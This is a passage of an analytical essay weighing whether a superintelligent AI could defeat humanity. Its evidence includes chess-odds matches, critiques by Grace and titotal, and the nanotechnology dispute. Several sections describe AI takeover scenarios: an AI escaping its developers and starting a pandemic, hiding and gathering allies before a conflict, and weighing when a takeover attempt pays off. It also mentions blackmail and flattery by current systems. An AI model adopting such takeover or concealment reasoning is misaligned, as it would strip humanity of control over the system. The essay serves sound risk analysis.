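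RAND's argument is also hard to place. Suppose that AI becomes far more intelligent than people and wants them dead, but can't reach everyone. Cappelen and his coauthors define "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so this AI doesn't qualify, and the case seems to belong under technical plateau. But they assess technical plateau mainly by asking whether AI will keep getting more capable at mental tasks. A reader who does the same will give no weight to the possibility that AI becomes extraordinarily intelligent and still can't threaten humanity's survival. That reader will have left out Walsh's objection, that people confuse intelligence with power, without answering it.

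The definition of destruction can distort the result in the opposite direction. It includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It leaves out cases where AI rules the world but allows people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. If that rule were permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe in the usual sense, but this definition counts it as survival.

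Dung concludes that the survival method gives an upper bound on the risk because it may miss ways to survive, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound because they may miss ways to be destroyed. He suggests using both to find a range, and treating a conflict between them as a sign that at least one estimate is wrong. For example, Carlsmith's revised estimate is more than 10% by 2070, while the moderate optimist's upper bound is 6.25% over a few thousand years. Their definitions of catastrophe differ somewhat, but it would still be hard to believe both estimates.

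The bounds hold only if the individual estimates are right. Someone who is too hopeful about alignment will get an "upper bound" that is too low, however many survival stories he has missed. The range between two such bounds is useful for finding disagreements, but the true risk could still be outside it.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted a stalemate among AIs as a fifth story and agreed that their method in principle gives only an upper bound. But they doubted that the bound is much too high. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons he might not: illness, a better party, or a babysitter who cancels. It would be fairly surprising if he stayed away for some other reason.

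The comparison works for parties because everyone has seen many people miss them. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, or fail to, so we have no similar basis for thinking that the list includes the main causes. A single critic added a fifth story. If it had a 50% chance of success after the other four failed, it would halve every total in the table, while a 10% chance would cut them by only a tenth. Cappelen and colleagues' reply gives reasons to doubt that a world of many AIs would be safe, since the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, or the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around.

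### Who has to make the case

Cappelen and his coauthors think their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising stories about its destruction. In their example, someone gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of success, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5%, she has to believe that alignment or oversight would then save humanity more than 75% of the time.

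This is a fair demand to make of someone who claims that the risk is below 5%, because her claim commits her to these numbers. But pessimists have commitments too. Anyone who thinks that destruction is more likely than not, and that the four stories are equally likely to succeed, has to give each less than a 16% chance. Dung draws the same conclusion, and says that neither side can treat its own view as the default.

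Asking for stories of survival instead of catastrophe also adds no evidence. Someone could write stories in which the world survives a dropped pencil and ask sceptics to defend each one. The sceptics would answer that a pencil has no way of destroying the world, and give that story a probability of almost 100%. With AI, the answer is less obvious because there are substantive reasons to worry, and the argument has to rest on those reasons however someone phrases the question.

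In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and his coauthors fail to show that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. He points out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they never claimed to prove alignment would fail, only to give reasons for assigning success a lower probability. They add that countries hold back partly because they fear the damage their rivals could do, and that people may be unable to inspire such fear in a vastly more powerful AI.

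## Predicting who wins without predicting how

Whether the threat of retaliation would deter a powerful AI depends partly on who would win the fight. People who argue from AI's general features think they can predict the winner without knowing how the AI would fight, and they usually use chess to explain why.

A beginner playing against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, can't predict Carlsen's moves. If he could, he would be able to play as well as Carlsen. But he can predict that he will lose, and he would be foolish to change his mind just because nobody can tell him which move will beat him. According to this argument, humanity would be in the same position against a superintelligence.

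### What chess ratings can predict

Chess players can put a number on this kind of prediction. In the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, player A's expected score against player B is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A's rating is 400 points higher, E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. If it is 800 points higher, E is 1/1.01, or 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds in A's favor by ten.

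After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant multiplied by the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the constant is 20, a player with a 400-point lead drops 18 points for losing and gains about 2 for winning. The formula therefore extrapolates from a long record of games, and it is less reliable for huge gaps because people rarely play such one-sided matches.

The prediction relies on fixed rules and equal starting forces as well as this record. Both players know every legal move, and neither can get outside help or switch the other off. Since they start with the same pieces, the difference in their results must come mostly from skill.

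None of this applies to a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. No such conflict has happened, so neither side has a rating. Nobody knows all the possible moves. At the start, people would control nearly all the weapons, factories and power stations. The prediction could still be right, but it needs support other than the chess analogy.

MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI thinks the weaker side would do even worse in real life than in chess, because a superintelligence would have many more options. That is plausible, since the side that is better at finding good moves benefits more from having more moves to choose from. But the weaker side would have more options too, including some that no chess player has, such as cutting off the opponent's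 electricity.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument in more general terms in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish hard calls, where small changes in circumstances could alter the answer, from easy calls about where a process will end up. According to a review by Adler, a former OpenAI employee, the book treats questions about when superintelligence arrives, how people build it and how it defeats humanity as hard calls. Adler gives two examples of easy calls. An ice cube will melt in a cup of water, although nobody can predict how each molecule will move, and the chess program Stockfish will beat you, although you can't predict its moves.

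The ice cube shows that an outcome can be predictable when the path to it isn't. But people can predict that it will melt because they understand how heat flows, have seen a lot of ice melt, and know the temperature around it. In a freezer, it would stay frozen. Someone making an easy call has to know which conditions matter and whether they hold. For superintelligence, the important condition is that its advantage in intelligence outweighs all of humanity's other advantages, which critics dispute.

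The book includes one detailed account of extinction, a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Sable escapes its developers, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to make the danger more concrete, not to predict what will happen. If a biologist showed that one step wouldn't work, Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a real superintelligence would do something else. By the same reasoning, a reader who finds every step convincing shouldn't become more confident in the general argument just because the story is vivid.

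Kraus finds the story more useful as a guide to defence. Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and each suggests something people could strengthen, such as the security of AI companies and biological laboratories. He also objects that the world around Sable hardly reacts. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague. Kraus thinks this is unrealistic today and will be even less plausible once AI is as capable as Sable. The objection applies beyond this story, because alarmed people would be an obstacle to almost any method an AI chose.

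### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, a stronger player can make a game fairer by starting without one of their pieces, which players call giving odds. The results of these games also provide some evidence of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, at least in chess.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal describes playing handicapped games against the chess engine Stockfish. He estimated his rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549, which gave him a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an ordinary game. He won about 90% of the games when Stockfish played without its queen, and about half when it played without its two bishops. But when it was missing only a rook, he needed roughly 50 games to win one, because his extra rook sat in the corner while Stockfish attacked him elsewhere.

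He exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual piece values, he started the queen games with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to trick him with. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. titotal replied that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

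Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this experiment. It chooses moves as if the other player will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set traps that only a weak player would fall into. One commenter compared Stockfish to an AI that abandons a plan to trick a laboratory because it assumes the staff are superintelligent too.

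The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another superhuman engine, have since trained versions of it to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two earlier matches in which the engine gave up a knight. In March 2024, a version without this training lost to the grandmaster David Navara. In the fastest games, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Navara won four, drew one and lost one. That December, a version with the training played Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara. In ten games at the same speed, Liang drew four and lost six.

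Larry Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster who adjusts these engines' settings, explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* why they do so well from behind. If the engine looks too far ahead, every move appears to lose, and it picks whichever would last longest against a perfect opponent. The team restricts its search so that it still tries moves that a human might answer badly. When it gives up a queen, it examines only about 800 positions per move.

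The project has now tested the engines against many strong players:

| What the engine gave up | Opponent | Human's thinking time | Games | Engine's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9 | 94% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 16 | 88% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14 | 68% |
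| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 59 | 75% |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 34 | 41% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 10 minutes + 3 seconds a move | 77 | 90% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 8 | 44% |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 31 | 71% |

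Even elite players found these results hard to believe. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura expected the engine's missing rook to help him more than it did. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters played the engine when it gave up its queen for a knight, and only Xiong finished ahead.

Benjamin did far better with more time. Kaufman (2024) had warned in the thread about the match that time pressure played a huge part in Benjamin's earlier defeats. With about seven times as long to think, he won two games, lost one and drew five (quoted in Blass, 2025, in the same thread), while the engine still took only a second or two per move.

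*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), which covers the games with the most thinking time, estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would play evenly against an engine that starts without a rook. The Elo formula gives that player an expected score of about 0.1% in an ordinary game against an engine as strong as Stockfish. Very roughly, then, the rook is worth more than 1,100 rating points to a player that good.

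A large advantage in resources helps only if its owner can avoid losing it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat the rook-odds engine scored at least 97% for accuracy on Lichess, the website where they played.

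### From missing pieces to missing armies

The odds games show that titotal was right about the principle but used an opponent that made the human side look too strong. Someone who had watched only Navara's match would also have underestimated the engine's strength nine months later. We should be similarly cautious about claiming that a superintelligence couldn't overcome a particular disadvantage.

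But some disadvantages are too large to overcome. A chess player with only a king cannot win, because a lone king cannot deliver checkmate. A newly built AI on its developer's computers, without money or allies, might be closer to that position than to that of a player missing a knight. At first it would depend on people for electricity and repairs, and titotal imagines the world's armies combining against it if they discovered it early.

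Unlike a chess player, though, an AI could build up its strength before a conflict began. The LessWrong commenters argue that an intelligent but weaker party would hide, make alliances and gather resources instead of starting a fight it was likely to lose. It might also persuade some of its opponents to change sides. Much therefore depends on whether people would notice in time. The odds games can't test this because both players can see the whole board.

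The strongest players in the table lost badly when they had to move quickly, which is a worrying sign for humanity because a real conflict might put everyone under similar time pressure. Chess players take turns, so a fast engine has to wait for its human opponent. In the real world, an AI could keep acting while people were still deciding what to do.

On the other hand, the odds engines had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers had used the results to improve them. The version that lost to Navara was already superhuman at ordinary chess, but it wasn't good enough to beat a top grandmaster when it started without a knight. An AI attempting a takeover could rehearse parts of the plan or run simulations, but it would have no record of real takeovers to learn from and might have only one chance.

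Human players have also found ways to limit the engine's advantage. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, the grandmaster Smerdon describes playing Komodo, an earlier engine, after it had given up a knight. He stopped looking for the objectively strongest moves and tried to simplify the position "at all costs", even giving up a good bishop to force an exchange of queens. People facing a dangerous AI might likewise do better to reduce what it can affect than try to outwit it.

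### Intelligence and other kinds of power

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that superior intelligence would outweigh everything else. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she argues that people get most of their power from shared knowledge and organisation rather than individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean.

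An AI somewhat smarter than any human might therefore still be much weaker than human society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about a hundred thousand people. John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, was one of them, but the work still took several years. Grace concludes that nobody should expect one slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons than a hundred thousand people can.

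Grace also looks for signs that more intelligent beings generally gain control over less intelligent ones, and finds few. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't control them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is useful but falls far short of controlling everyone else. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for trustworthiness also bring power, and people could deny an AI any of these. Corporations already pursue goals with abilities no individual has, and she thinks much of the usual argument for AI doom would apply to them too, yet people generally keep them under some sort of control.

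This evidence is strongest against the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people would quickly take over. It is weaker against the same claim about a superintelligence, because the gap between an average person and someone with an IQ of 130 may be tiny in comparison. Grace rightly replies that people differ greatly in some skills, such as chess, where about 2,000 Elo points separate the best and worst players. But skill at chess doesn't help much with acquiring an army, whereas a superintelligence would by definition also be better than people at planning, persuasion and science.

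MIRI suggests imagining, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists rather than a lone genius. They would work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow them down, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. But it expects them to plan carefully, use simulations and find ways to run quicker tests. Kraus thinks some inventions might still take a long time, especially if the AI were only moderately superhuman.

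Grace's own argument gives some support to this picture. If societies are far more powerful than individuals because many minds share what they learn, then many AI systems that cooperate well could be very powerful too. She thinks AI systems would probably absorb information and coordinate better than people. She also says the outcome depends on how much thinking they can do in total. If together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over, but if they were as capable as a million human civilisations, they probably could.

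People would have AI tools, so comparing a future AI with today's unaided humans would be a mistake. Kraus adds that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then and help stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another instead, because people wouldn't know how to control the agents' goals. Their prediction that humanity would lose therefore depends partly on how badly alignment has gone.

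Humanity's head start in resources might not last, either. Suppose an AI controls one ten-thousandth as much wealth as everyone else combined, and this ratio doubles every year. The AI would catch up after about 13 years. In this invented example, a modest beginning could become dangerous, but people would have more than a decade to notice. They could tax the AI, confiscate its property or shut it down, if they hadn't come to depend on it.

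### Planning in a chaotic world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman raised a different doubt in 2022, arguing that long-range planning has limited benefits in chaotic settings, where small differences grow until they change the result. A superintelligence might be far better than people at predicting tomorrow's events but only slightly better at predicting events ten years away.

Weather forecasting shows how steeply the returns can fall. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast remains useful for about:

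T = d × log₂(L / e)

Here *e* is the error in the initial measurements and *L* is the largest error the forecaster can accept. If errors double every two days, each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the measurements allows about ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Grace likewise expects that AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, and suggests that any scheme much more complicated than the ones people already attempt might fail because of uncertainty.

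An AI wouldn't necessarily need a long-range forecast, though. A sailor can reach port without predicting every wave, because she keeps correcting her course. MIRI makes a similar point about Stockfish, which changes its plan as soon as something blocks it. One LessWrong commenter who sympathises with the argument from chaos suggests that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead.

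A small advantage can also add up over many contests. A side with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds. Stockfish's win is easy to predict because a chess game contains so many chances to make a slightly better move. The outcome of a takeover attempt that relied on one surprise attack would depend much more on luck.

Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore strongest against an AI that commits to a long, elaborate plan and can't easily change it. Secrecy would make the plan even harder to change, since each correction might give the AI away. The argument is much weaker against an AI that can act openly for years, perhaps because people have put it in charge of important institutions.

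### Animals and armies

People who expect a superintelligence to win often point to humanity's power over other animals. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on human decisions, because of guns, chainsaws and other tools they could not have foreseen. This is good evidence that a large enough advantage in intelligence can eventually overcome a physical one by unforeseen means.

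Grace's explanation of human success makes the comparison with chimpanzees less direct. People with brains much like ours had little power over the planet for most of their history, and gained it only after building up shared knowledge over many generations. An AI could start with much of that knowledge, which might let it gain power faster. But chimpanzees never had the kind of control over humans that people have over AI systems, which people build, supply with power and inspect for signs of disloyalty. The comparison also fits takeover better than extinction, since people dominate the planet but have failed to exterminate rats despite centuries of effort.

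Another comparison is war between societies with different technology. Yudkowsky and Soares liken a fight with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, and MIRI compares armies from the 11th and 21st centuries. Few people would expect either older army to win, and its commanders would have trouble imagining many of the weapons used against them.

But the modern army arrives with its weapons already made and an industrial society to supply more. A modern general who travelled to the 11th century alone would know about tanks but be unable to build one. These examples show what happens after a superintelligence has turned its knowledge into much better technology, but they provide little evidence that people would let it get that far.

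Real conquests have also been less one-sided than the imagined battles. The Spaniards who defeated the Aztec Empire had steel weapons and horses, but they relied on many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban, yet it left Afghanistan in 2021 without defeating them. An AI might win allies as the Spaniards did, and it might not limit its use of force as the Americans did. Even so, technical superiority doesn't guarantee control over people who keep resisting.

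### Whether there would be a fight

In all these comparisons, the two sides are already in conflict. Stockfish tries to win because its developers built it to, so its success doesn't show whether an AI built for something else would attack people. Like MIRI and RAND, Adler treats motive and ability as separate questions. He distinguishes the book's claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone from its claims that such an AI would have unintended goals and would achieve them best without thriving humans.

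Kraus doesn't consider any of these claims settled, and Grace doubts that most goals would make a takeover worthwhile. She would like some good romance, for example, and taking over the universe might help a little, but the effort would far outweigh the benefit. An AI might find a takeover much easier than she would, but someone has to show that it would be easy enough to be worthwhile.

An AI's chance of winning can affect whether it attempts a takeover. Suppose it can achieve 40% of what it wants by cooperating with people, all of it if a takeover succeeds, and none of it if the takeover fails. It does better by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40%. Stronger defences could deter it, while a belief that it was certain to win would remove one reason for restraint. Someone who estimates the chance of an attempt and the chance of success separately should allow for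 the effect of one on the other. An AI might also misjudge its chances and attack when it was likely to lose.

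## Whether unimagined methods can be inferred

People who expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity often add that it would use a method nobody has thought of. Critics suspect this is a way to avoid defending any particular method. Whether the inference is fair depends on why some methods are hard to imagine and how good the reasons are for thinking one of them would work.

### Strategies people can't foresee

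Yudkowsky uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for our inability to imagine all of an agent's strategies. The entry *Cognitive uncontainability* on Arbital, a reference site he wrote for, gives superior intelligence as the classic cause. But a less intelligent agent can also surprise people if it searches among options that they find hard to explore. In an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002, a program evolved electronic circuits to find one that would generate a regular signal. The program had no information about radio, but one of its circuits worked as a radio, picking up a signal from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

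An agent is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't, and can use them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. She would understand a plan to run river water over surfaces indoors. But if a visitor from our time showed her a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it, she wouldn't see that it would cool her house, because she wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

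If a superintelligence were uncontainable only in the ordinary sense, experts listing takeover methods might leave out its best one, but they could still judge that method once somebody proposed it. If it were strongly uncontainable, they might list the right method but give it a probability close to zero.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the chess argument into a short proof that people can't foresee everything a superintelligence will do. Anyone who could foresee everything would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still make statistical predictions better than chance. The proof, if sound, shows only that a superintelligence will sometimes surprise us, and the surprise could be an odd way of doing something harmless or an ingenious plan that fails.

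### Rich domains

How much an agent can surprise people also depends on the domain it acts in. Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if its possible strategies are too numerous and have too little pattern for people to find all the best ones, and if people can't easily use its known rules to set firm limits on what an agent could achieve there.

Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can check every game, and people can learn to play perfectly. Even a superintelligence could only draw against someone who knew the basic strategies.

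That holds only if the players are limited to moves on the board. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that uses the transistors in its computer as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The computer running a game is part of the real world, so a program may have many more options than the game's rules suggest.

Yudkowsky concedes that an agent can be strongly uncontainable in one domain and not in another. No agent is uncontainable in tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, so strong uncontainability can't be a general property of an intelligent system. In some domains, people also know enough to set limits on any agent. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, where we can be confident that nobody, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. He also quotes a weaker argument against the possibility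 of faster-than-light travel, which would make it even harder to explain why we see no sign of aliens.

Limits like these are only as reliable as people's knowledge of the domain, and they may not apply outside it. Physicists have made minute amounts of gold in particle accelerators, a method no alchemist would have thought of. Experts can also be wrong within their own field, as the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test were. *Which Future?* (2026), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, opens with their mistake.

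A takeover would involve several domains, and the inference to unimagined methods is stronger in some than in others. RAND's finding that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland rests mostly on physics and arithmetic, and a cleverer attacker wouldn't change it. RAND's expectation that isolated communities would protect themselves from a disease depends on how people behave. The inference is stronger there because human psychology is a much richer domain, in which people keep discovering new ways to deceive one another.

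One possible defence is to narrow the AI's domain by running it on an isolated computer and tightly restricting what it can send to people outside. Yudkowsky has asked how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, that this had worked. He left open whether the answer was closer to 20% or 80%.

### From "we can't rule it out" to "it exists"

None of this shows that a winning method exists. Arbital describes a strongly uncontainable agent as one that "can win" with options people didn't imagine. So calling a superintelligence strongly uncontainable in a conflict with humanity assumes that it could win. That assumption may be true, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

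The air conditioner example makes the inference look easier than it is, because we know that air conditioners work. Someone in the 11th century who expected later generations to have unimagined ways of cooling a house would have been right, but the same reasoning could have led her to expect a wheel that turns forever without fuel. People in the Middle Ages couldn't rule out such a wheel. Inventors designed them for centuries, and all of them failed because the laws of physics don't allow it.

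Inferring that an unknown method exists is safer when something already does what the method would have to do. Birds gave people a good reason to believe flying machines were possible long before anyone could build one, and that reason still held after early designs with flapping wings failed. For AI takeover, the nearest equivalent is humanity's rise over other animals, though the two cases differ in many ways.

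Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, splits the problem into two questions. The first, which doesn't involve AI, is whether the laws of physics allow a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple way to destroy the world. The second is whether a superintelligence could discover one. He finds that people's intuitions about the first question differ enormously. Many can't conceive of such a recipe, while quite a few of the imaginative scientists he has asked find it plausible.

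Nielsen's best evidence that small causes can have enormous effects comes from nature. About 2.4 billion years ago, some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which very likely poisoned many other kinds of life. This happened without any intelligence, but it was slow, and it doesn't show that anyone could design something similar that worked quickly on people. On the second question, Nielsen points out that a superintelligence could be far more capable than we are and still be a long way from knowing everything. His intuition is that such recipes probably exist and that an early superintelligence could find them.

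### The nanotechnology dispute

People who argue from general features sometimes name a method. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, an AI could design microscopic machines, made of diamond-like material, that copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. He offered it as a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might do better.

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into what had happened to the underlying science. titotal, the blogger who played handicapped chess against Stockfish, is a computational physicist who simulates matter at very small scales. In the early 2000s, a group of researchers set out to build tiny factories that would assemble objects atom by atom, and hoped to have commercial ones by 2030. Almost all their publications were theoretical. The one experimental team that joined them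 gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images of its surface. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether they had put an atom in the right place. titotal thinks theorists could easily have missed such a practical problem.

He concludes that "not proven to be impossible" doesn't mean "inevitable". He guesses that such factories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever arrive. Enthusiasts for the technology have a poor record of predicting its timing. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would exist by 2010.

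Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied that titotal should have asked whether a million superintelligences could build the machines within a few years, regardless of what human scientists had managed. He put the chance that a diamond-like version is physically possible at about 80%, while titotal put it between 0% and 10%. Living cells already show that tiny self-copying machines can exist, and the two nearly agreed when they allowed any material. Kokotajlo gave 95% to something far more impressive and versatile than ordinary life, and titotal gave more than 95% to something at least more impressive than bacteria and viruses.

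Their main remaining disagreement was about speed. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. An AI using human laboratory workers would have to go at their pace, and one working without them would first need people to build it an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with an obedient nation of helpers might build one in under a year or two. He guessed a 50% chance that they would produce some very powerful technology of this kind, but only about 5% that it would be made of diamond-like material. He admitted that he had made up the 50%, and thought titotal's numbers were no better founded. titotal doubted that so many superintelligences would cooperate, and thought someone in the obedient nation would probably warn the rest of the world.

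Naming a method was therefore useful because it turned a vague disagreement into questions that evidence can help answer, about how fast laboratories can work and whether a large project can stay secret. It also exposed a weakness in Yudkowsky's example. A lower bound has to be something a superintelligence could definitely do, but by the end of the exchange even Kokotajlo thought the diamond version was unlikely.

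The general argument hardly changed, though. Kokotajlo wrote at the outset that if the machines took ten years or more, superintelligences would probably have better ways of taking over. A critic commenting on LessWrong's copy of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* called titotal's evidence largely irrelevant. titotal replied that he had set out only to investigate one method Yudkowsky had proposed, not to refute AI risk as a whole. Refuting one method is weak evidence against all methods, but people who present a method to make the danger believable should accept that the danger becomes somewhat less believable when the method fails.

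Critics can rule out whole families of designs at once by attacking what those designs have in common. *Grey goo is unlikely* mentions a complaint that the chemist Richard Smalley had made up an unworkable design and argued against that instead of what the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed. To avoid the same mistake, the paper goes through the ways in which tiny machines might differ from living things and be superior to them. For example, a machine built largely from a rare material would struggle to find enough of it to reproduce, whatever the rest of its design. This approach still covers only differences that somebody has proposed.

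### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

If the general argument doesn't depend on its examples, critics may reasonably ask what could count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nothing could, and they describe Yudkowsky and Soares's book as closer to theology than to science. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and were answering people who say their work will destroy the world.

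Barnett and colleagues mostly dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that AI systems trained by today's methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours. They say that people rarely, if ever, catch current systems plotting to kill everyone, and that the bad behaviour cited in the book's online supplement, such as blackmail and flattery, is all recognisably human. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of what an AI wants, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison everyone. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable".

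Whatever its merits, this complaint is about whether a superintelligence would attack people, not about the methods it could use. A colleague's kindness is evidence that she won't poison the cookies, but not that she couldn't. Similarly, friendly AI systems may be evidence that a superintelligence wouldn't attack, but they provide very little evidence about whether an attack would succeed.

Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long middle stage in which, as with Microsoft, nobody could easily switch them off but they also couldn't easily take over the world. People would then see problems while they were still small enough to correct. In a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. objects that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model that destroyed humanity would gain nothing by it. An AI that would attack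 only when it expected to win would look just as harmless until then as one that would never attack. This weakens the evidence from good behaviour, but it also leaves the pessimists with little evidence for their own view.

Some defenders of the general argument also say it is unfair to call only the pessimist's view unfalsifiable. An observation can favour one theory over another only if it is more likely under one than the other. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone and someone who expects it to arrive and do no harm may agree about almost everything that will happen first. If so, today's evidence can't refute either of them. Critics reasonably reply that an astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can normally say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. Someone who claims to understand AI well enough to be 95% sure of doom should likewise be able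 to predict something unusual about the years before it.

A claim can also be true even if nobody can test it yet. Before telescopes, people couldn't check whether the planets were other worlds, but they were. The lack of a test is a reason to rely on the quality of the arguments and avoid extreme confidence, but it doesn't justify putting the probability at zero. A sceptic who is nearly certain that no unimagined method would work can't easily test that view either.

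### Why advocates may withhold detail

Advocates could make their case easier to check by publishing detailed methods. But according to Nielsen, the better someone describes a way to cause extinction, the stronger their argument becomes and the more likely it is that somebody will try it. He calls this a paradox of persuasion. He once heard an investor complain that pessimists never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. He sympathised, but called their vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve".

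Even a hint about a dangerous method can be risky. In the 1970s, the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple he didn't want to describe it. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) reports that Taylor's published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own.

Someone who has no method can give the same excuse, and outsiders can't tell the difference. Advocates could partly solve this problem by showing a method in confidence to experts who doubt the danger, and letting them report whether it held up to their criticism. That would help only with methods that human experts can judge.

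Advocates may also be reluctant to give examples because critics tend to refute the example and stop there, as the dispute over tiny machines shows. Nielsen adds that any pathway people can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so a concrete scenario always seems to leave out what makes a superintelligence dangerous. This claim seems slightly too strong. A novelist can describe a detective who persuades every suspect to confess, even if the novelist couldn't do it, and a person could likewise describe a plan with steps that need superhuman skill. But the description wouldn't show that anyone could carry out those steps.

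A good argument that a disaster is coming may also lead people to prevent it, and the person who made the argument may then never be able to show that she was right. For example, if someone had convincingly shown around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would probably not have built them.

In his 2025 essay, Nielsen sketches a scenario in which a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to help it start a pandemic, then raises a series of sceptical objections and answers each of them. He says that he includes the scenario only to show how arguments about this risk tend to go, not to convince anyone. The objection he considers best is that governments, police and laboratories would stop the attack in other ways, with AI to help them. He thinks this would work in the short term but may fail if dangerous abilities spread faster than institutions can adapt.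 Readers can follow and dispute this reasoning without learning anything that would help someone carry out such an attack.

### Evidence short of catastrophe

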